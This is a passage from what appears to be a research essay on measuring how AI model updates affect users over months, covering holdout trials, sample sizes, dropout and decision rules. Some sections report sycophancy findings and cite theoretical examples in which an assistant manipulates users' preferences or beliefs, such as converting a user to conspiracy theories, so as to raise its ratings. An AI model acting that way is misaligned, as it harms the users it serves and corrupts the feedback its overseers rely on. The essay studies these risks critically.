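| Controlled trial | Random assignment shows what caused a difference | People drop out, may behave differently because they know that researchers are watching, and usually take part for only a few weeks |
| Field study | It covers many real people and tasks | It can't separate the assistant's effect from other causes, and companies hold most of the data |
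| Simulated users | Researchers can test dangerous situations without exposing anyone to them | Simulations become unrealistic over long periods, and they can't reveal risks that are missing from the simulator's training data |

A company could avoid the main weaknesses of the first two methods by combining them, running a six-month holdout of ordinary users and surveying both groups. University researchers can't do this without the company's help, since they don't control which model people get. Simulated users are more useful before launch, for finding patterns of replies that deserve a closer look. As Li, Jiang and Liu point out, a simulated user becoming distressed doesn't prove that a real one would.

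### Behaviour, use and outcomes

Li, Jiang and Liu divide the evidence into what the system does, how people use it and what happens to them. For example, an assistant repeatedly endorsing a user's views is system behaviour, a user asking it for advice more often is a change in use, and a user becoming less satisfied with her friends is a worse outcome. Each kind of evidence can help explain the others, but a company can't substitute one for another.

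By this division, OpenAI's sycophancy scores measure behaviour, while daily return visits and heart reactions are patterns of use. The three-week sycophancy trial is one of the few studies to cover all three.

Li, Jiang and Liu use the term "trajectory neglect" for the failure of safety work to consider harms that depend on a history of use. They imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and none breaks a rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations he accepts and make it harder for him to consider others. They present this as a possibility to investigate and don't claim that it is common.

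Under these proposals, each company would state what its evidence covers, including which settings it tested, on whom and for how long. A company that had tested only single questions with memory switched off would have to say so. Researchers would also specify in advance what would count as harm, because people often ask for advice because they want to change, and a user who becomes more confident may have been helped.

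The main objection addressed in the proposals is that long studies may delay useful products. The proposed answer is to ask for more evidence when the assistant's role is more personal. A permanent personal adviser would need much more follow-up than a tool for one isolated task, which would need little. Companies could test reversible safeguards while they wait for better evidence.

This is sensible, but it is hard to apply to a general assistant, which people may use for tasks as different as formatting a table and discussing a divorce. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, cites a British study in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used chatbots marketed for companionship. If companies could choose the standard of evidence by how they advertise a product, most of this use would fall under the lower standard.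 It would be better to set the standard by what people use the assistant for.

### What *Better Feeds* would require

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to start a new holdout every year and leave its members on the old design for at least 12 months. Platforms would publish the combined results without identifying anyone. The results would show whether users who received the year's changes were better off than users who did not, but platforms would not have to reveal what the changes were. Moehring and colleagues expect publication to change companies' incentives, because everyone could see when a year of updates had raised engagement but left people less satisfied.

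The auditor is there partly because a company could stop maintaining the old system. People in the holdout would then get a worse and worse product, and the new version would look good by comparison. An assistant company could do this unintentionally, for instance by letting the old model's web search break. The auditor would therefore examine the systems both groups used as well as the results.

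Such holdouts would be a large change even for feeds. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a later commentary, reports that most platforms keep no holdout for longer than three months and that a small service may not be able to spare enough users. Like the original report, the commentary is about feeds, so anyone applying the rules to assistants has to adapt them.

The safety exception is the hardest part to adapt. Moehring and colleagues would let a platform give the holdout any change meant to prevent direct and immediate harm, as long as it doesn't also increase engagement or revenue. On a feed, that might be a filter for posts about suicide, which the company can add without changing the rest of the ranking. In an assistant, the fault may lie in the model itself. A company that discovers its old model encourages delusions can't ethically leave people on it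 for the rest of the year, but moving them to the new model would end the comparison.

*Better Feeds* also proposes a rule that would be easier to apply, requiring platforms to disclose how they measure long-term value to users and which metrics they use to judge their product teams. Under such a rule, outsiders could see how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction, which it has promised to weigh heavily, and whether its staff have a target for daily active users.

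Results from a yearly holdout would arrive too late to help decide whether to launch a particular update. They would mainly help the company check whether the quick measurements it used to approve a year's launches had led to good decisions.

### What the law requires

US states have begun to regulate chatbots, but mostly in ways other than tracking users over time. JCOTS counts about 100 bills introduced in 2026 and 16 that governors had signed by the end of July. Most proposals share provisions such as reminders that the chatbot isn't human, procedures for users in crisis and stricter protection for minors. They also include company reports, which may be annual and cover safety metrics and harmful incidents.

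None of these common provisions requires a company to follow the same users over time, though a particular state's law may. An annual report can contain useful figures, such as how often a chatbot referred users to a suicide helpline. But that number could rise because more users were in danger or because the chatbot had become better at noticing danger, and it doesn't show whether the users who were referred called the helpline.

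JCOTS recommends that Virginia's behavioural health department collect data from local mental health services on crises associated with digital products. The data would cover actual user outcomes, including those of people who had stopped using the chatbot. But to help judge an update, the services would also need a comparison group and a record of which assistant and version each patient had used.

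The federal SAFE BOTs Act would require the health department to run a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would also stop states from making their own laws on the matters it covers. The bill had been introduced but not passed when JCOTS reported in August 2026. Four years is long enough to observe slow effects. But a company that released updates as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o in its first year would release about 20 in that time, so the study would be more useful for general policy than for decisions about any one update.

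The European Commission used concepts from *Better Feeds* in its guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which lists this among the institute's successes. The guidelines do not create a general duty to measure what happens to the users of an assistant.

### Judging releases or training on the results

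A company could use long-run outcomes to judge releases, for example by withdrawing a model if its users were lonelier than the holdout group after six months. It could also use them as a reward signal for training the next model. Mitchell and colleagues favour doing both, and suggest converting long-run measures into limits that a model must stay within or scores that it is trained to raise.

Training on outcomes would optimize for something closer to what people want from an assistant, but the signal arrives late and carries little information. After six months, a user may have exchanged thousands of messages with three versions of a model, and a single survey rating doesn't show which replies helped her.

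Developers may be tempted to train a second model to predict a user's wellbeing from each conversation, and to use the prediction as the reward. Mitchell and colleagues suggest something similar, rewarding a model according to psychological signs in what users write. This would bring back the problem Meta had with heart reactions, because a model rewarded when users sound cheerful could learn to steer them away from talking about their troubles.

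Even with better measurement, an assistant can raise its score by changing the people who give it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, so it calms her worries about her health, which works better than encouraging her to keep to her diet. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although she would have been horrified by this outcome at the start.

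Their second example can be put in numbers. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he scores the first one he is shown at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and from then on he scores each one at +100. If the system shows him one in each of H rounds, his total score is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

If leaving Bob alone scores 0, converting him scores higher whenever there are more than two rounds, and the score rises the longer he stays. A system optimized only for the first round would have left him alone. In this example, optimizing for the long run creates the incentive to manipulate him. Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the period can create other incentives to influence people, so it isn't a general solution.

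Scoring everything by what the person wanted at the start would protect Alice and Bob, but it can trap people in their old preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for a man named Charlie, who begins by endorsing his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The paper compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change. Each one either risks harmful influence or is so cautious that the system's best action in many situations is to do nothing.

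These arguments come from simple models and don't show that any assistant has learned to change its users in this way. A model could learn to do so only if training rewarded it for ratings that its earlier replies had influenced. Training on long-run reports would do that, so the objection applies more strongly to this proposal than to training on a rating of a single reply.

A company that uses long-run outcomes only to judge releases isn't fully protected either. If it surveyed Bob after six months, he would report that he was very happy with the new model. But training searches through a huge number of possible replies for whatever raises the score, while a company judging releases chooses among a few models that it built with other aims as well, so its choices would push in the same direction much more weakly. Companies therefore have good reason to use long-run outcomes to judge releases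 first, and to keep some of them out of training even if they later train on others. Some of the outcomes kept out of training should not depend on the user's opinion, such as what a student can do without the assistant.

A more modest proposal is to train on delayed ratings. If the assistant praised a business plan, the company would ask the user to rate that response a few months later, when they knew how the business was doing. Hindsight simulation avoids the wait by having a model describe what would probably follow from a piece of advice, which the rater reads before giving a score. Both methods address the user's ignorance of the consequences. Hindsight simulation depends on the model's accuracy, though, and the model will probably be better at predicting that an unprofitable shop will close than how a friendship will go.

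Neither method addresses cases like Alice's and Bob's, who knew what had happened and approved of it because they had changed. Delayed ratings therefore seem best suited to practical advice whose results the user can check, and least suited to conversations that may change what the user values.

### The objection from privacy

To find out whether users have become lonelier or lost touch with reality, a company may have to collect some of the most sensitive facts about them, which it could then use to sell them things or keep them talking. Li, Jiang and Liu acknowledge this danger and write that trajectory safety "must not become a justification for unlimited surveillance". They would have companies collect as little data as possible, with consent, and delete it after a limited time. Mitchell and colleagues add that one consent form at the beginning isn't enough for a long study, because people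 should be able to change their minds about what they share.

Much of the tracking needed to judge an update requires only a record of which model each person had and their answers to a few questions, so a company doesn't have to read conversations. It can compare the average answers of people with and without the update, then delete the individual answers. Following one person's conversations for months to catch a crisis early is far more intrusive and needs a stronger justification.

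Mitchell and colleagues also suggest local differential privacy, in which a person's device adds random errors to the data before sending it. Suppose the question is whether the user has lost a close friend this year. The device sends the true answer three times out of four and the opposite answer otherwise, so a "yes" proves little about anyone. If 10% of people have lost a friend, the company will receive

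0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 30% "yes" answers

Since the company knows the error rate, it can calculate the true figure as (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 10%. The errors make this estimate less precise. In this example, the company would need about nine times as many answers to make up for them, which a large company could collect more easily than a small one.

### Who decides what is good for users?

A company that launches models according to their effect on people's lives has to decide which effects are good. It might count time with friends as a benefit and so penalise an assistant that suits people who are happy alone. Sharma and colleagues, who want assistants to support people's autonomy, argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgment for theirs may disempower them even if the aim is to help.

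One reply is that companies can't avoid deciding what counts as a good product. A company that judges updates by approval and return visits already treats these as signs of one. Measuring loneliness as well would give it more information without forcing any user to live differently.

A company can also let users set much of the standard for judging outcomes. It could ask them at the start what they hope to get from the assistant, and later whether they got it and whether they regret anything. Under the definition Sharma and colleagues use, users are harmed when they are misled or act against their own values. The user is usually the best judge of those values. Following an assistant's advice or losing a skill isn't harmful in itself. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer steer by the stars, for example, has lost nothing that matters to her.

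She is not a perfect judge, since the assistant may have changed what she values, as it did with Alice. Asking at both the start and the end would show when the two answers conflict, but not which one should count. *Better Feeds* also lets each platform define the harms and benefits it tracks. A company could therefore choose measures on which it expects to do well, so the disclosure rules are as important as the measurements. Li, Jiang and Liu would have experts and participants help choose the measures, and they warn against reducing a person's interests to a single score.

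The objection is strongest when a company acts on its measurements without telling anyone, for example by training an assistant to nudge people towards more active social lives. It is much weaker when the company withdraws an update because more of its users had a psychotic episode or said they regretted following its advice. Few people would object to a company trying to avoid those outcomes, even if they disagreed about how many friends a person should have.

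## How a months-long test of an assistant update could be built

To find out what an update does to people over six months, a company has to keep a random group on the old model for that long and compare it with people who got the new one. Few chatbot studies last nearly that long. The longest controlled trial that Mitchell and colleagues list ran for 12 weeks, and it was about how intimate people felt with a chatbot, not the effects of an update. A company would have to adapt and combine methods from the platforms and the shorter assistant trials.

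### Why a feed experiment doesn't transfer directly

Assistant companies seem to run far fewer experiments than platforms do. Han and colleagues could compare ten versions of Meta's chatbot and Li and colleagues had 27 experiments, while a large platform runs at least 10,000 a year. Companies probably run many more assistant tests than they publish, but the gap also has a technical cause. A platform can enter the same user in many tests at once if the changes affect separate parts of the product, such as a button and a notification. A new model writes every reply, so a user can't be in two model tests at the same time. From a typical experiment at Meta, teams could settle only a handful of the comparisons they wanted to make.

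With so few experiments, a company can hardly learn a surrogate index, because it needs at least one long experiment for each proxy. If the company ran one six-month test at a time, it would need two years to learn an index of four proxies, and it might replace the model about ten times in that period. The company should therefore measure the long-run outcome directly and use its few long tests to check whether its early signals predict that outcome.

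Even that check takes years. If early and late results agreed in all of five long tests, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 45%. If they agreed in all of 15, it could be as high as 18%. These are the upper limits of one-sided 95% confidence intervals. The company should also choose which updates to test by a fixed schedule, such as every second major one. Platforms usually save long tests for their most important changes, as Sigerson and colleagues report, and then can't tell whether the results apply to ordinary ones.

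People can use an assistant more whether it has become better or worse, so the test should record use but not judge the update by it. The company also has to keep everything except the model the same in both groups. In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default model for people on its free and cheapest plans and, in the same announcement, lifted the limit on free users' text messages, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. If free users then sent more messages, nobody could tell from the total whether they liked the new model or just no longer ran out of messages.

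Many of the outcomes that matter never appear in the logs, so the company has to ask people about them or set them a task. Four measures would cover a good deal:

- satisfaction with friends and family, which fell in the three-week sycophancy trial;
- whether the person acted on the assistant's advice, and whether they regret it;
- loneliness, on a scale that psychologists have already validated;
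- a short exercise without the assistant, such as finding the flaws in a business plan.

The test includes the exercise because, unlike the other three measures, it doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Adding more measures would raise the chance of a false alarm. Testing each of four main outcomes at a quarter of the usual significance level, to compensate for that risk, already requires about 42% more participants than testing one.

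### How much of the effect appears in a week

On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its final effect on daily use. Nobody has published a comparable figure for assistants. Suppose that they behave alike, and that the effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, as learning about ads did at Google. Then

share of the final effect after t days = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

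The share is 1 − 2^(−7/30), or about 15%, after seven days and about 80% after ten weeks. These figures depend heavily on the 30-day half-life, which is a guess for assistants.

| Assumed half-life | After 7 days | After 10 weeks | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 29% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 month | 15% | 80% | 98% |
| 3 months | 5% | 42% | 75% |

These are the effects on the last day of each period. A company that averages over the whole period will see a smaller effect. With a half-life of one month, the average is about 8% of the final effect over the first week and 50% over ten weeks. The company should base its main result on the last month of the test rather than the average since launch.

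Small early effects also require more users to detect, because the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect's size. Detecting an effect at 15% of its final size takes about 45 times as many users as detecting it at full size. A week-long test of a very large group can make up for this, but only if the effect does not later change sign.

A sign reversal can occur when two effects develop at different speeds. In an invented example, an update raises retention by 1 percentage point immediately because people enjoy it, and eventually lowers it by 2 points because they lose trust. If the loss has a half-life of a month, the net effect is

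1 − 2 × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

The effect is +0.7 points after a week, zero after a month, −0.6 after ten weeks and −1 in the end. The early result is accurate, but no amount of extra data from the first week would reveal the later loss.

Six months seems a reasonable length on these assumptions. It also covers about six renewal dates for a monthly subscriber, who may lose interest but not show it until the next renewal. But it may be too short. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects they saw after three weeks would grow or level off over months or years, and Pandora listeners took more than a year to react fully to extra advertising. A company that measures the effect every month can at least see whether it is still growing at month six, and extend the test if so.

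### When the next update arrives

OpenAI released a major update to GPT-4o about every ten weeks in the model's first year, and the pace hasn't obviously slowed. *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, an article by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 and released GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of September. A company that starts a six-month test must therefore decide in advance what each group will get when newer models come out.

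M0 is the old model, M1 is the update, and M2 and M3 are the next two updates. The updates come ten weeks apart. There are at least four ways to run the comparison.

| Design | One group gets | The other group gets | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both versions | M0, M0, M0 | M1, M1, M1 | The effect of this update if nothing replaced it |
| Hold back all updates | M0, M0, M0 | M1, M2, M3 | The combined effect of three updates |
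| Skip one update | M0, M2, M3 | M1, M2, M3 | The effect of having M1 for ten weeks, and how much of it lasts |
| Keep one difference through every update | M1, M2, M3, each trained with little weight on ratings | M1, M2, M3, each trained with more weight on ratings | The effect of relying more on ratings |

The choice can change the sign of the result. In an invented example where each version affects users immediately, their average satisfaction with their social lives would be 70 out of 100 with M0, 68 with M1, 71 with M2 and 72 with M3. After 30 weeks, a company that froze both versions would find that M1 had lowered satisfaction by 2 points. If it had held back all updates, it would find a 2-point rise and might conclude that its launches had gone well, although M1 had done harm. If it had let people skip only M1, it would find a 2-point loss in the first ten weeks and no difference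 afterwards, unless the harm had lasted.

Freezing both versions gives the clearest answer about a single update. But real users would have had M1 for only ten weeks before M2 replaced it, so if M2 corrects the fault, the frozen comparison overstates how much harm launching M1 did. A fault may also survive several updates, because companies often train successive models on similar data and reward signals. Sam Altman complained of "the last couple" of GPT-4o updates, not only the one that OpenAI withdrew. If a user spends half a year with three sycophantic models in a row, a six-month test of M1 is a better guide to the effects on that user than a ten-week test.

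Holding back all updates tests whether the company's recent work as a whole has been good for people. This is the design in *Better Feeds*, and it needs only one old model. The group Sigerson and colleagues convened lists separating the effects of individual changes in such a test as an open problem, perhaps to be addressed with short experiments on each change.

A company could measure both effects with three groups. One stays on M0, one stays on M1, and one receives each update like other users. Comparing the M0 and M1 groups gives the effect of the update, and comparing the M0 group with the third group gives the combined effect of all updates. The third group requires surveys but no extra model. This design seems best for updates whose effects the company has reason to worry about. For others, skipping one update is cheaper and still shows most of the effect if the half-life is a month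 or less.

Keeping one difference between the two groups' models through every update avoids the problem of replacement, because both groups receive the improvements in mathematics or coding. Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows that a company can train versions of a model that differ in the weight on a single signal. But the company would have to train and check every update twice, and the same difference in weights might produce a large difference in behaviour in M1 and a small one in M3. The company would also learn about only one change to its training, while an update usually combines many.

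### How many people it takes

The usual formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Ibrahim and colleagues put the fall in social satisfaction in the sycophancy trial at d = 0.20. (Another version has 0.26, which would make the required sample sizes below about 40% smaller.) With d = 0.20, the formula gives 15.7 / 0.04, or about 390 people per group. The trial had about 340 per group, so a repeat of the same size would miss a true effect of 0.20 about one time in four.

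A real update would probably need a much larger test. Everyone in the trial discussed personal dilemmas, while many people use an assistant mainly for spreadsheets and recipes. Assume that the update affects one user in ten as strongly as in the trial and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then a tenth as large, d = 0.02, and

n per group = 15.7 / 0.0004 ≈ 39,000

If 5% of invited people complete the surveys, which is another assumption, the company has to invite about 780,000 people per group, or about 2.4 million across the three groups.

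ChatGPT had around 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). OpenAI would therefore have to invite about 0.2% of them. A company with 10 million users would have to invite almost a quarter. If it invited 5% instead, it would have about 8,300 people per group and could detect an average effect of about 0.04. It could then notice harm as strong as in the trial if that harm affected a little over one user in five.

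Even OpenAI can only detect effects down to a certain size, and two successive updates probably differ much less than the trial's assistants did. If the effect on each affected user were also only a tenth as large as in the trial, d would fall to 0.002. OpenAI would then need 3.9 million completed sets of surveys per group, which would take about 79 million invitations per group. For an effect that small, it makes more sense to test the model's behaviour directly, or to run a smaller trial with an exaggerated version of the change.

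The company can reduce the number of participants it needs in two ways. The simpler way is to survey people before the test and compare each person's later answers with the earlier ones. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7, the required number is multiplied by 1 − 0.7², which cuts it by about half. The other way is to invite mainly people who already ask the assistant for personal advice. If the update affects half of the people chosen this way, the average effect rises to 0.10 and the required number falls to about 1,600 per group. The company would have to choose them by what they did before the test, and the result would apply only to such users.

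### From invitation to debrief

The company should invite people, get their consent and give them the first survey before it assigns anyone to a model. If it assigned them first, an irritating new model might put some people off joining, and the groups would differ from the start. Assigning people after they join also means that the company has to keep an old model only for participants. If one in ten of those invited joins and half of these stay to the end, about 78,000 people per group take part, rather than 780,000.

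| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Month before the test | Invitations, consent, first survey, random assignment |
| Months 1–6 | Each group keeps its assigned version or sequence. Participants answer a ten-minute survey every month, and the company checks for harm. |
| Months 7–8 | All groups get the current model. Participants answer a last survey at the end. |
| Afterwards | The company tells people which version they had, lets them withdraw their data, applies its decision rule and publishes the results. |

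The company should assign models by account, so that each person uses the same model throughout the test. Assigning a model to each conversation separately would produce ratings quickly, but it couldn't show how using one model for months affects someone. People who use the assistant without logging in can't take part, because the company can't track them over time.

The company should invite people from among everyone who was active in the past three months, say, so that it also reaches occasional users.

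Existing users notice when a model changes, and they may react to the replacement itself. ChatGPT's growth slowed in autumn 2025 after the backlash to GPT-5, and as competition increased, according to a report by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). In a test, only the M1 group has its model replaced, so the early difference between the groups combines the effect of the new model with any annoyance at losing the old one. New users aren't losing a model they were used to, so the company can also assign them to M0 and M1 and analyse them separately to see whether the difference remains without a replacement.

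Participants ideally shouldn't know which version they have, as in the sycophancy trial. This is hard when the company announces its updates and journalists write about them. People who learn that they have the older model may rate it lower just because it is older. At the end, the company can ask participants which version they thought they had, to see how many had found out. It should also disable any menu that lets participants choose another model, or count people who switch as members of their original group.

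Monthly questions about loneliness might make people warier of confiding in an assistant. All groups would answer the same questions, so the comparison would still be fair, but the result might not apply to ordinary users. To check, the company could give a tenth of participants only the first and month-six surveys and see whether their answers differ from the other participants'.

If the assistant has memory, a difference that remains in the post-period may come from the profiles that M0 and M1 helped build, as well as from the users themselves. The company can test for this without involving anyone further by giving the current model the same questions with profiles from each group and comparing how often it agrees.

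### People who leave and people who use a rival

In the sycophancy trial, nearly 16% of people with an assistant dropped out in three weeks, and the rate didn't differ significantly between versions. If people kept leaving at that pace, only about 23% would remain after six months. The pace would probably slow, since people who find a study tiresome tend to leave early. But paid volunteers in a three-week study may be more reliable than ordinary users.

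Dropout distorts the results most when the update causes it. In an invented example, 1,000 people in each group would each score 70 for satisfaction under M0. Under M1, 50 of them follow bad advice, fall to 30 and stop answering surveys. The true average in the M1 group is 68, but the 950 who still answer average 70, so the company sees no difference. Statistical corrections for missing answers, including the one Ibrahim and colleagues used, assume that the information collected can account for who leaves. That assumption fails here if nothing in the earlier surveys distinguished these 50 people from the rest.

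The company should send surveys by email and keep sending them to people who have stopped using the assistant. It can also randomly choose some of those who don't reply, offer them a much larger payment for a few answers, and use those answers to represent the other non-responders. If people still drop out of the groups at different rates, the company should report how the result would change if the missing people had bad outcomes.

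Many people also use more than one assistant. TVN24 reports about a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini and over a billion for Meta AI, so a person who dislikes M1 can easily switch to another assistant. Their use of ChatGPT will fall, but they may still get as much flattery as before. People in the M0 group may get from a rival whatever M1 would have given them, which makes the two groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

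The monthly survey should therefore ask which assistants people used and for what, and the company should treat the answers as another outcome. It should not exclude people who used a rival from the analysis, because the update may have led them to the rival. Excluding them would then leave only the people M1 suited, which would make M1 look better than it was.

### Stopping early, and asking permission

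A company that checks for harm every month will sometimes appear to find it by chance. If the two models are equally good, six checks at the usual 5% level give a roughly 15% probability of at least one false alarm. Clinical trials often stop early only for very strong evidence, such as a p-value below 0.001, and keep the ordinary threshold for the end. The company could do the same for gradual outcomes such as loneliness.

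It would be wrong to wait for statistical proof when the possible harms are suicide attempts or psychosis. A small committee from outside the company should read reports of serious cases as they come in and have the power to stop the test. It needs to watch the M0 group as closely as the M1 group, because the old model may be the dangerous one. A fix for an urgent safety problem should go to all groups at once, even if it makes the comparison less clean.

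If the committee stops the test, the company should move people to a safer model but keep surveying them, since the surveys may show whether the harm fades. Early gains for M1 in ratings or use are not a reason for the company to stop the test, because the test is meant to find out whether those gains are misleading.

Consent matters more here than in a week-long test of a button. People should know that for six months they may have an older or newer model than other users, that the company will compare how they are doing, and that they can leave at any time. They don't need to know which version they have until the test ends. Anyone who leaves should get the current model immediately. The monthly survey is a convenient place to ask participants for consent again.

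The end of the test could follow the example of a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, which an ethics board at Google DeepMind reviewed beforehand. After explaining the study to participants, the researchers let them request the permanent removal of their survey answers and messages. In a six-month test, removals could affect the result if people who had a bad time with M1 were more likely to request them, so the company should report the number of people in each group who did.

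### When ratings and outcomes disagree

OpenAI has promised to let problems with behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good, but it hasn't said how serious a problem must be to do so. A company running a long test can set that threshold before it sees any data.

Whoever runs the test first has to decide how much harm to tolerate, because no test can show that an update does no harm at all. Suppose the limit is a drop of 0.02 standard deviations in the main outcome. An update passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect lies above −0.02. If the interval extends below −0.02 and lies entirely below zero, the update has done harm. If it extends below −0.02 but includes zero, the test is inconclusive. With about 39,000 people per group, an update that truly has no effect would pass 80% of the time.

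This is stricter than asking whether the company has found significant harm. Under that weaker rule, an update would almost always pass a small, careless test.

| Ratings and use | User outcomes | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Better or unchanged | Pass | Keeps the change |
| Worse | Pass | Keeps the change if outcomes improved, and tries to fix what people dislike. Otherwise it drops the change. |
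| Better, worse or unchanged | Harm | Removes the change from its current models. If ratings had improved, it also stops approving similar changes on the strength of ratings. |
| Better, worse or unchanged | Not settled | Extends or repeats the test, and doesn't claim that the update is safe |

By the time the result arrives, the company may have replaced M1 two or three times, so it can no longer withdraw it. It can still check whether the current model has the same fault by comparing the M0 group with the group that received the updates, and by running M0 and the current model on a fixed set of questions. If the fault is still there, the company can train it out. Either way, it can use what it learned about ratings in later updates.

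The plan must specify even small details. Ibrahim and colleagues registered theirs in advance and published a list of their departures from it, including their failure to specify how they would calculate d, the effect size in standard deviations. This mattered little in their study, but a company that set its limit at 0.02 standard deviations could pass or fail the same update depending on which standard deviation it used. The company should deposit the plan with someone outside the company before the first survey, and name the person who will apply it, who shouldn't have a target for daily active users.

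### What the test would cost

The surveys are the cheaper part. At $12 an hour, the median rate in the sycophancy trial, eight ten-minute surveys would cost $16 per person. For three groups of 39,000, that is about $1.9 million, plus the cost of dropouts. A company with a billion users could easily afford this, but a small one might not be able to.

Keeping old models running is a bigger burden. Each frozen model needs its own servers, and a group of 78,000 may be too small to use them efficiently. Engineers also have to keep each model's web search, file handling and safety filters working as the rest of the product changes. In return, the company would always have a working copy of the old model. OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully restore the earlier GPT-4o, partly to keep the service stable. A company that had never switched the old version off might do this faster, but it would still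 need enough servers for all its users.

People kept on an old model also miss improvements, some of which matter more than tone. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer answers with factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, according to Asianet Newsable. In an invented example, the old model makes an error in 5% of such answers and the new one in 1.6%, and each participant asks one such question a week. Over 26 weeks, 78,000 people on the old model would receive about 69,000 more wrong answers than they would have with the new one. If the company had kept all 780,000 invited people on the old model, there would be ten times as many extra wrong answers.

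This is a strong reason not to freeze a model when the update makes it much more accurate. It would be better to keep a difference in tone between the groups through every update, so that both have the more accurate model. If that is impossible, the company could let people skip one update for ten weeks, or tell participants that their version makes more mistakes on medical questions and direct them to the current version for those.

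The test may also prolong exposure to a harmful version. For the first ten weeks, people in the M1 group are no worse off than everyone else who received the update. After that, other users move to M2 while the M1 group stays on M1. If M1 caused a serious crisis in one user in 10,000 over the whole test, about eight people in a group of 78,000 would have one, some of them only because the company had kept them on M1.

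A test of this size probably couldn't detect those eight cases. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, about 55 people in the group would show signs of psychosis or mania anyway, and an increase from 55 to 63 could easily be due to chance. The company would need groups of about 1.2 million to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like that, which would expose many more people. It should therefore look for rare and severe harm in the first ten weeks after launch, when nearly all its users have M1 and only the comparison group on M0 has to be large. A six-month freeze is better suited to common, milder effects, such as a gradual loss of satisfaction with one's friends.
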